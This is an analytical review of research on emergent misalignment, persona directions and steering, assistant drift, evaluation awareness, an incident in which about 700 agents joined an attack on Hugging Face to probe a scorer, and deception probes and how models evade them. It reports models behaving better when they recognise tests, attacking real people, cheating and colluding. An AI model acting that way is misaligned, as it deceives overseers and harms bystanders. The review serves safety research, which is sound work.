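Misaligned models tend to have several bad traits at once. A model fine-tuned on insecure code may not only write such code but also praise dictators and suggest crimes, much as a depressed patient may have insomnia and guilt along with low mood. The traits may share a cause inside the model, or they may cause one another, as symptoms do in the network theory of mental disorders. Doctors can seldom change one symptom alone, but researchers can intervene on the suspected cause or on a single trait in a language model.

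### Personas

The leading common-cause explanation is that a misaligned model has taken on a persona, a character with consistent traits. Models learn to imitate many characters from their training text, including villains. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice may make it more likely to imitate a villain, because villains give bad advice. The model would then show the villain's other traits too.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence of a shared cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the model on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance made it give malicious answers on other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation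 had increased most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making many answers incoherent. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four smaller models. A single feature made 62% of one model's answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice never produced more than 35%. Random features from the same pool almost never had such an effect.

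Researchers can compute persona vectors, also from 2025, without an autoencoder. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they start with a plain-language description of a trait and collect the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, and researchers can steer the model with it to strengthen or weaken the trait.

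A persona direction, like the refusal direction, gives a reductive explanation in terms of many units together rather than one location. So misalignment could have a common cause even if nobody finds a "misalignment neuron".

### One persona or several?

A feature that can produce misalignment may not be the one that normally produces it. Vetter and colleagues found that intervening on the features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it from the fine-tuned models.

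The features also produce different kinds of misbehaviour. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models. In Gemma 2, three features changed answers to the same prompt in different ways, producing fantasies of being worshipped, moralizing about gender, and calls for mass mobilization. The misbehaviour therefore seems more likely to have several related causes than a single one.

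Berg and Lulla (2026) argue in *Exploitation Without Deception* that some antisocial traits can occur without others. They steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three features related to manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences. On 12 questions about how it would act in different situations, the model's average score rose from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale. For example, it became more willing to take credit for a team's work, but it still scored the minimum of 1 on the two questions about deception.

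Two questions are little evidence, but they could have shown a change. When prompted to play a Machiavellian character, the model averaged 4.83, and its average could not have exceeded 4.33 if both deception answers had stayed at 1. Berg and Lulla also tested steering in a separate deception game and found no effect. The Machiavellian prompt had no effect there either, so the game may be too insensitive to show one.

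Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, provide a broader test. They raised each of 24 traits in turn, in three models, and measured what happened to the others. If a single cause carried all the influence, the effect of raising trait A on trait B would be a product,

S(A→B) = c_A × λ_B

where c_A is how far raising A shifts the common cause and λ_B is how strongly B depends on it. Raising honesty or raising cooperation would then change the other traits in the same proportions. Hunter and colleagues instead found three clusters of traits, which together accounted for only about half of the variance. Some effects also don't fit a simple scale from good to bad. Fine-tuning for cooperation, for example, made the models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

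These results count against a single cause, but Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the irregularity may be noise. The results also don't establish that the traits sustain one another. Examples of cooperation may directly teach a model to comply with harmful requests, without a cooperative trait causing the compliance.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) compares 24 models on 37 behaviours and finds that one factor explains 60.2% of the variance. Self-preservation is the only behaviour that does not fit. But a developer who trains carefully against one bad behaviour probably trains against the others too. That alone could produce a general factor across models, even if the behaviours had separate causes within each model.

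### A learned character

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that fine-tuning can give a model a "character", a lasting disposition that governs its behaviour on every subject. They fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model to answer the same questions in an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character, and another language model scored the results. Training on evil answers made the models far more misaligned than training on ordinary wrong advice. It also left their scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, whereas wrong advice lowered them, so the misalignment was not a side effect of lost knowledge. The researchers could also train a character to appear only when a certain word or phrase preceded the prompt.

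We should expect a model trained on evil answers to become evil. Su and colleagues found almost no misalignment from wrong advice, but Vetter and colleagues found rates of 17% to 35% from subtly harmful advice, so the contrast between evil answers and wrong advice also depends on the data and the scoring. Calling character a "latent variable" is an interpretation. If character were the single common cause of the traits, they should become statistically independent once it is held fixed, but Su and colleagues did not test this. They say character is probably not the only hidden variable involved. To show that character causes the traits and is not just a name for the pattern, researchers would have to identify it separately from the traits and change it.

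Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, comes closest to doing so. He had Qwen2.5-14B process the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing them as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. He repeated this for four subjects, including medicine and code, and found that the main directions of difference overlapped across subjects far more than random ones would. He fixed these directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then intervened on them in three ways.

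| Intervention on the persona directions | Effect on misaligned answers | Same intervention on random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout harmful fine-tuning | Fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed from the fine-tuned model as it answers | Fell by about a third | No reduction |
| Added to the original model | Rose from 0.0% to as much as 45.4% | No misalignment |

This is the best evidence for a common cause, but it comes from one model. The first result is also hard to interpret, because with the persona directions removed, the model did not learn to give bad advice even on the subject it was trained on. Nadaf may have removed its ability to represent a reckless speaker at all, in which case it had learned no bad behavior that could generalize to other subjects.

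In the second experiment, about two thirds of the misalignment remained. Nadaf could not tell whether fine-tuning had created other routes to misalignment or removing the directions so late was too weak an intervention. Symptoms that sustain one another can outlast their original cause, but this is an unlikely explanation here because the model answered the test questions separately, so a bad answer to one could not cause a bad answer to the next.

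The same reasoning applies to emergent misalignment in general. A fine-tuned model can misbehave on the first question of a new conversation, when it has no earlier answers to influence it. A loop through the conversation therefore can't be what makes the misalignment broad, though it could keep bad behaviour going once it has begun. Traits might still influence one another during training or within a single answer.

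### Twelve symptoms in twelve models

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) looked for such loops in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*. Their co-authors include Denny Borsboom, who developed the network theory. They studied 12 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They do not claim that the models suffer.

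They chose six symptoms of depression and six opposite symptoms of mania, leaving out any that don't apply to a language model, such as disturbed sleep.

| Dimension | Depression | Mania |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Depressed mood | Manic mood |
| Self-view | Low self-esteem | Grandiosity |
| Bias | Negativity bias | Positivity bias |
| Morality | Guilt | Lack of remorse |
| Risk | Risk-aversion | Risk-seeking |
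| Aggression | Self-harm | Hostility |

An ordinary sparse autoencoder might not have a feature for guilt, so they built a supervised one. They had language models write sentences expressing each symptom, and trained the autoencoder to minimize

reconstruction error + labelling error + sparsity penalty

The middle term forces the first 12 features to indicate which symptoms a sentence expresses. The researchers could then use each of these features to measure a symptom and to steer the model towards it.

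Next, they asked each model the same 30 questions, five per dimension, in each of 50 steps. One question was "Are you generally sad and depressed?" When the model answered a question, it saw the other 29 questions with its answers from the previous step, in random order. It never saw its previous answer to that question, so it could not just repeat itself. In steps 1 to 25, the researchers steered the model towards one symptom, but only on the four questions most closely related to that symptom. In steps 26 to 50, they did not steer it. They ran all 50 steps ten times for each symptom.

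Steering towards one symptom activated others, and many of them stayed active after the steering stopped. Depression symptoms mostly activated other depression symptoms, and mania symptoms other mania symptoms. An algorithm that infers causal links from time series found many within each group, some of them forming cycles, and few between the groups. Lee and colleagues kept only the links that appeared in at least 70% of 1,000 resampled versions of the data.

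Steering also changed decisions in simulations of a counselling conversation and a coconut-collecting game. A model steered towards negativity bias made fewer helpful choices and more aggressive, deceptive, apologetic and avoidant ones.

The network theory also predicts that symptoms that sustain one another should be hard to suppress. To test this, Lee and colleagues gave the models two kinds of previous answers. The first came from steps 25 and 50 of the main task, when several symptoms were active together. For the second, they had steered all 30 answers towards a single symptom. The total activation was similar in both. They then told the models to respond normally, using three versions of the instruction, including one that promised a reward and one that threatened punishment. The instruction reduced the symptoms less when several were active together. For example, one model replied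 that it did not experience self-esteem when a single symptom was active, but still called itself unworthy of good experiences when several were.

In larger models, symptoms spread and persisted more, and the inferred networks were denser. Larger models followed the instruction to be normal better overall, but activating symptoms together added more resistance to it than in smaller models. In most models below 4 billion parameters, symptoms were instead harder to suppress when activated alone.

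### What else could produce the loop?

Lee and colleagues discuss three other explanations. They accept that the models are partly matching patterns in their training text, but say this is compatible with a network because the model still needs some mechanism to produce the patterns. That is reasonable. *PERSONA* (2026) provides other evidence that models learn links between traits from text. It reports that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" are similar, probably because writers often describe anxious people as distracted.

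A second explanation is that the model just keeps its answers consistent in meaning. Lee and colleagues reply that 30 answers about a single symptom are more consistent than answers about several, so they should have been harder to correct, but in the larger models they were not. This reply works only if consistency means staying on one theme. Answers that express low mood, guilt and pessimism where each fits the question describe a more believable depressed person than 30 answers that all express guilt, even to a question about problem-solving. A model might well be harder to correct when its answers describe a believable person.

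The third explanation is that the model is playing a persona. Lee and colleagues object that "persona" is too loose a term to yield testable claims. That was a fair criticism of much casual talk about personas, but researchers can now measure a persona direction and remove it. The task also encourages role-play, because its instructions describe the model as an AI agent "capable of subjective experience".

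After step 25, the steering is off and the weights have not changed, so only the text of the previous answers connects one step to the next. Suppose the model infers how depressed the speaker is by averaging the six depression symptoms in those answers, then writes new answers that show each symptom at 98% of that average. Raising any one symptom by 1 unit would raise all six by 0.98/6, or about 0.16, at the next step. An algorithm would find arrows from every symptom to every other, although the symptoms affect one another only through the inferred character. The depression would also persist, with about 60% (0.98²⁵) left after 25 steps without steering.

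Lee and colleagues could not have detected such a character with their causal analysis, because they assumed that no unmeasured variable inside the model affects several symptoms. They call this assumption strong and often hard to justify. Their results therefore show a real loop through the model's own answers, but they don't show whether the symptoms directly affect each other inside the model.

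The choice of features adds to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues took the 12 symptoms from psychiatry, and language models that know psychiatry wrote and labelled the training sentences. Like a probe, a supervised autoencoder can find a direction that the model doesn't use as a unit. The researchers say their theory doesn't require natural units, and steering with these features did change behaviour. But the clusters partly reflect the choice of two opposite syndromes, and a feature that nobody labelled could connect the symptoms. Relying on labels carries another risk. When Berg and Lulla picked features by searching for words such as "narcissistic", steering changed how the model described itself but not its choices in the 12 situations.

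### What an induced state can establish

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, November 2026) sets out what would count as evidence that a machine shares a psychiatric process with people. Researchers must show that the machine's history caused the change in it, that only a shared process explains the change, and that the change fits one theory of that process better than rival theories. The most serious alternative explanation is that the machine is extrapolating from training text that describes how patients behave.

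They applied these criteria to 43 studies. Eleven fully met the first criterion and 25 partly met it. No study of a machine trained on text had tested for extrapolation and ruled it out. Three studies had compared a psychiatric theory with its rivals, all inconclusively. Two language models coded the studies and agreed closely on how to classify them, but no human checked their coding, and one of the studies was Schulz's own.

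Schulz and Scheuber also show how to test for extrapolation. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and lower again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers to predict a person's scores after reading the same texts. The models predicted both the rise and the fall, and their approximate size. The original result therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 was in an anxiety-like state or made a good guess about how an anxious person would answer.

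Lee and colleagues' experiment is only partly open to this objection. The first intervention acted on activations, not the prompt, so the initial change can't be a response to a description of depression. But by step 26 the model is reading 29 answers, many of them gloomy, and another model could probably predict the next answer from those alone. The state would also disappear in a new conversation, whereas emergent misalignment persists because it is in the weights. Evidence for a loop in one therefore doesn't support a loop in the other.

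Schulz and Scheuber use learned helplessness as their example of comparing theories. Dogs that had received uncontrollable shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. The other was that passivity was the default and animals with control learned to overcome it. Decades of behavioural experiments fitted both theories. Researchers then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they turned a wheel to end shocks. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which only the second theory predicted.

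### An intervention on which the accounts disagree

A comparable experiment for language models could build on Lee and colleagues' task, beginning after the steering stops. Researchers would have to replace the guilty answers with neutral ones and also control the direction that represents the character. If they only replaced the answers, the model would infer a less depressed character from the edited text, and its other symptoms would weaken whether they share one cause or sustain one another.

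| Intervention after step 25 | If symptoms act on one another directly | If one inferred character carries the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Make the answers about guilt neutral, hold the character direction at its raised level | Symptoms that depend on guilt weaken | Other symptoms stay the same |
| Leave the answers alone, hold the character direction at its normal level | Symptoms persist | All symptoms fade together |

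The first row corresponds to curing insomnia without directly affecting anything else. The result could also be mixed, with guilt affecting some symptoms directly and the character accounting for the rest.

The experiment needs several controls. The character direction may overlap with the 12 symptom features, so researchers should subtract the overlap first. They should also check that the model can still express each symptom when steered towards it alone, to avoid repeating the complication in Nadaf's experiment. Random directions of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. Two simultaneous interventions can also interfere with each other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that some pairs of persona vectors reinforce each other when researchers steer with both, and others work against each other.

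Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Nadaf's removal of the persona directions resembles the second row, but he tested separate questions with no loop between them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while preserving how it plays other personas. That would show whether the assistant's character can shift while the other personas stay intact, but not whether the assistant's traits sustain one another. Lee and colleagues have released their trained autoencoders and task design, so the main thing still needed is a direction for the depressed character.

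## How much of the explanation lies outside the model?

In Lee and colleagues' models, the text of earlier answers kept new answers gloomy after the steering stopped, so a researcher who examined only the weights would miss the cause. A stronger claim is that some behaviour can be explained only in relation to the model's surroundings, much as Borsboom, Cramer and Kalis count the roulette table as part of a gambling addiction. Long conversations, safety tests and groups of agents are good places to check this claim, because the same weights can produce very different behaviour there.

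### Drifting out of character

Developers train a chatbot to play a helpful assistant, but it can slip out of that character in a long conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this. The researchers had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer 240 questions in the role of each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and again as themselves. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from those for the default assistant. This gave them a direction, similar to a persona vector, and a model's position along it indicates how much it is acting as the assistant. Steering a model along this direction also changed its character. A Qwen model playing an economist normally said that a Chinese laboratory had developed it, but when steered away from the assistant end, it said it was born in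 São Paulo.

The researchers ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about AI and self-awareness. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

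The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues infer that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on where it was before. If so, a change of subject should bring a drifting assistant back, whereas the depression in the symptom-network simulations outlasted the stress that set it off.

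These numbers don't show whether the latest message moves the model by itself. A message about grief usually comes from a conversation that has been about grief for some time, so it would predict a position far from the assistant even if the model had got there gradually and the latest message had no effect by itself. Sending the same message after different conversations would be a better test, and one of the case studies comes close to this. Qwen had taken on the role of a broker in illegal information and was answering every unethical question. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to the assistant's usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. So the recent messages had a strong effect, but the role still had some influence.

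Drift can also have a cause inside the network. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which a Llama 2 model drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to Lu and colleagues, the researchers who ran the experiment traced the drift to the model's attention heads, which gave less and less weight to the instructions at the start of the conversation.

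A model that has left the assistant character is more likely to do harm, but its distance from the assistant only roughly predicts how harmful it will be. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen many harmful questions while it played many different roles. The correlation between its position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

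To prevent drift, the researchers set a lower limit on the model's position. If h is an activation vector, v is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the limit, they replace h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. If the limit is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2 and the formula adds 2v, which brings the position up to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying this in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence.

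That figure comes from jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful role. The evidence about natural drift is a handful of replayed conversations. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The unmodified model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the limited one answered cautiously. But the replay kept the user's messages the same, and a user who had received cautious answers might have written something else, so the experiment shows how the limit changes individual replies but not how it would change a whole conversation. The users were also simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable available.

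### Recognizing a test

A model can also behave well in a safety test because it has recognized the test. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation.

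A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to separate the two. Based on readings of the models' internals, a judge model concluded that recognition of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those of Opus 5.5, a slightly older model. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no indication of whether the models' choices became better or worse, or by how much.

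Anthropic had measured such an effect in an earlier model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files before an inspection. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of them it remarked that the situation looked like a test. The researchers then suppressed, one at a time, 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent tests, fiction or suspicious material. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder. Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two short prompts, such as one that described the scenario as fictional and one that described it as real. The researchers also tried some of these directions on two other sets of scenarios.

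| Scenarios | Unmodified model mentions a test | Unmodified model misbehaves | Model misbehaves with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing ten random features in the first set produced no misbehaviour, so an arbitrary disturbance does not explain the increase. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, more than Sonnet 4.5 did under any of the interventions. In an earlier, unsteered version of Sonnet 4.5, the test-related features predicted misbehaviour only weakly. The interventions may also have done more than hide the test. In one example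 the model deleted the files without any of its usual deliberation, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired its reasoning.

Researchers can also change the surroundings and leave the activations alone. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that they could complete by cheating, with and without an extra line at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line reduced cheating by Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but by the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, the line's effect depends on the model, and any figure for how often a model cheats has to specify what the prompt contained.

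However, what a model writes about its situation may not drive its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repetitions, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Yet it also attacked frequently in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In those cases, the belief that the targets were simulated looks more like an excuse than a cause. The attacks might therefore continue even if a developer removed every sign of a test or suppressed the model's representation of one.

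### Seven hundred agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a cybersecurity test, though OpenAI had meant them to work separately. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

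According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if they obviously cheated, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the scorer worked. Agents built on one another's discoveries, and one agent that had inherited another's work directed much of the effort. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that the agents together pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

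Copies of a single internal model accounted for nearly all of this activity. The model's weights can't explain why some copies joined and others did not, because all the copies shared them. The difference must come from what each copy had read and done, and from the random choices made in generating text. One agent recognized the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Comparing its activations with those of the agents that joined would be useful, but the investigators could not run the model and had to rely on transcripts. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* worries that harmful coordination may not be obvious from any individual transcript.

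### Do surroundings act only through internal states?

A reductionist can reply that the sad message, the clue that a scenario is a test and the suggestion from another agent all reach the model as tokens. They can affect what it does only by changing its activations, which researchers can read and change. Lu and colleagues made models safer without altering the users' messages, and Anthropic made one misbehave without altering the scenarios. Nanda points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's researchers did not need a near-complete account of how Sonnet 4.5 works. They got results with a crude method, subtracting the difference in activations between two prompts.

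The reply is correct about how surroundings act, but it leaves out much of what a developer needs to know. Let s be a situation, h the model's internal state and b some bad behaviour. The probability of the behaviour is then

P(b) = Σₛ P(s) Σₕ P(h | s) P(b | h)

The last factor, P(b | h), omits the situation because the situation affects b only through h. This is true if h is the complete internal state, but only approximately true if h is a position on one axis, as the angel and the demon show.

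Suppose researchers know that a model misbehaves exactly 8% of the time when it does not represent its situation as a test, and never when it does. If it recognizes 96% of tests, it will misbehave in about 0.3% of them. If it mistakes only 10% of real situations for tests, it will misbehave in 7.2% of those, more than twenty times as often. The mechanism is the same in both settings, so researchers could not tell from even a perfect account of it which rate to expect.

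The reductionist can answer that the model's weights also determine P(h | s), so a researcher can run the model on any situation she can write down and see which state results. But she still needs to know which situations will occur, and the weights don't contain that information. Anthropic concedes in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that understanding a model's behaviour in contrived tests "even perfectly" would probably not be enough to give confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

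In a conversation, the situations also depend on the model. Users respond to its replies, so an intervention that changes the replies changes the later messages too. When agents communicate, one agent's output becomes part of another's situation. Suppose each of 100 copies of a model has a 1% chance of starting a forbidden project and a 50% chance of joining one that it hears about. If the copies can't communicate, an average of one will take part. If they all can, there is a 63% chance that at least one will start a project, in which case about half of the others will join. The average rises to about 32, even though each copy's weights and dispositions are the same in both cases.

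Like the roulette table, this example counts only against an account that stops at the boundary of one individual. A wider account can treat whole agents as the parts and include their messages among the interactions.

The subject of the conversation is more useful for predicting drift, because a developer can know in advance that people will bring their grief to a chatbot. But she can't stop users from grieving, so to repair drift she is better off using the internal direction and limiting how far the model moves along it.

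Test recognition is harder to address, whether by changing the model or by changing the test. Suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested helps researchers discover that a good test result may be misleading, but it doesn't fix the behaviour, and in Sonnet 4.5 it made the behaviour worse. To predict what a model will do in real use, researchers need test scenarios that it can't tell apart from real use. Such scenarios are becoming harder to create. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, although the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

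For groups of agents, knowing which agents communicate with each other is currently more useful for predicting and fixing the group's behavior than anything known about the inside of the model. In the example with 100 copies, keeping them apart reduces the average number of participants from 32 to one, while halving each copy's willingness to join reduces it only to about 17. Internal measurements could still supply the 1% chance that a copy starts on its own and the 50% chance that it joins others. A developer who can't separate her agents because they need to work together would have to change those probabilities instead.

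## Can an internal warning sign be useful without a full explanation?

Doctors often act on things they can't explain. In the 1980s they noticed that women carrying a child with Down's syndrome tend to have low levels of the protein alpha-fetoprotein in their blood. Hospitals began to use this in screening, although nobody knew why the level was low. Raising it would not change the child's chromosomes, so the protein helps doctors predict the condition but not control it. Doctors can also control an illness without explaining how the treatment works. Lithium prevents many manic episodes, and psychiatrists have prescribed it for more than half a century while disagreeing about how it works. Even when doctors can explain a disease, they may be unable to control it for a long time. Linus Pauling and colleagues traced sickle-cell disease to an abnormal form of haemoglobin in 1949, but the United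 States approved the first drug for it only in 1998.

In language models too, researchers can predict or control a behavior without being able to explain it. A probe might predict that an answer is deceptive, and steering might prevent the deception, before anyone knows how the network produces it. But people can trust an unexplained marker only in the kinds of cases where they have tested it, and so far deception probes have done much better on familiar cases than on new ones.

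### Probes that read lies backwards

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a model instructed to be either honest or deceptive. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), these probes scored between 96% and 99.9% on strategic deception that was not in their training data. The score again measures how reliably a probe ranks deceptive answers above honest ones.

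A model that has learned to deceive because training rewarded deception is a harder case. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues of four models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The probes' average score outside the subject they were trained on fell to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. The training had not rewarded the models for fooling the probes.

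A probe that had stopped working would score about 50%. A lower score means that it tends to classify lies as truths. A plausible reason is that a probe trained only on truthful answers may track either the true answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two are the same. When the model lies, they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the model's upcoming answer gets every case backwards.

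The experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* fit this explanation. At the final layer, probes trained only on compliant answers scored near zero on lies, while probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive answers scored 100%, so the information was present in that layer. But a developer who uses a probe on a new model has to know in advance which of the two things it detects. Neither a model's rate of deception nor its confidence in its answers predicted how the probes would do, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

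Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions used to train a deception probe accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They advise organizations to decide which kinds of deception they fear and train a probe for each, though this doesn't help detect a kind nobody has thought of.

Models can also learn to evade a probe. Gupta and Jenner found in 2025 that probes that score each token separately were highly vulnerable to this, while probes that score a whole reply were robust.

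### Finding a lie to test a probe on

A doctor can check a blood test for Down's syndrome by examining the child's chromosomes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers have no comparable check for deception. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To label an answer as strategic deception, a researcher needs to know what the model believes and is trying to do.

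Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether deception is intended. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model trained to summarize loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its bias, but it may equally have picked up a habit of harsher wording.

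Role-play causes another problem. In one test from a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were safe, but also described its own posture and voice, as if it were writing a story. The benchmark would label this reply dishonest. But an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying, and when the researchers told the model to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

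In other tests, the prompt may change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, this difficulty disappeared. So a model's answer that looks like a lie about its identity may be sincere.

Bad labels can make a probe look worse or better than it is. A probe that doesn't flag the secret agent's speech would be marked wrong, though it may be right. Researchers can avoid most of the ambiguity by using only cases in which the model writes down its plan to deceive. But a probe that does well on those cases may only be detecting written talk of deception, and would then miss a model that deceives without writing down its plan.

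Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to see whether the deception depends on what the listener believes. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the dog is probably acting out of habit. Testing each example this way takes work, though it is easier with a model than with a dog.

### One bad case in 10,000

Suppose researchers solve these problems and build a probe that catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If one case in 10,000 is bad, a million cases include 100 bad ones. The probe flags 95 of those but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

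This is already an excellent probe. If the scores of good and bad cases are normally distributed with equal spread, it would score a random bad case above a random good one 99.8% of the time. A probe that did so only 96% of the time, the bottom of the range Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found, would catch 56% of bad cases at the same false alarm rate.

A second check can improve matters a great deal. In terms of odds, an alarm multiplies the odds that a case is bad by the ratio of the two detection rates:

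odds after the alarm = (1 / 9,999) × (0.95 / 0.01) ≈ 1 / 105

If a second check is as accurate as the probe and its errors are independent of the probe's, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 95 again, to about 0.9, or a probability of 47%. In the table, the second check examines only the cases that the probe has flagged. In the last row, it repeats half of the probe's false alarms, so its errors are not independent.

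| | Bad cases flagged, out of 100 | Good cases flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe and an independent check | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Probe and a check that shares half its false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

Errors could easily overlap this much. If a user is writing a novel about a swindler, two probes trained on similar data may both react to the swindler's lines.

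Even the alarm in the first row can be useful if responding to it takes little effort. Only 0.9% of its alarms are correct, which is too few to justify shutting a model down, but a flagged case is about 95 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random, which may justify a closer look. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing the alarms from a million cases would take about 840 hours, or about 16 if an independent automatic check screened them first. A probe used this way would meet Sahib Khalsa's standard for a biomarker because it improves decisions.

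The probe could also show that a model is getting worse, even when most individual alarms are false. If bad cases became ten times as common, the number of alarms per million cases would rise from 10,094 to about 10,940. Chance variation is only about 100, so the rise would be obvious as long as people still used the model for the same kinds of task.

Neither use helps with bad cases that the probe misses. If the probe scores a new kind of lie as more honest than honest statements, it will flag almost none of those lies, and a second check that examines only flagged cases will miss the rest.

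### What could serve as a second check?

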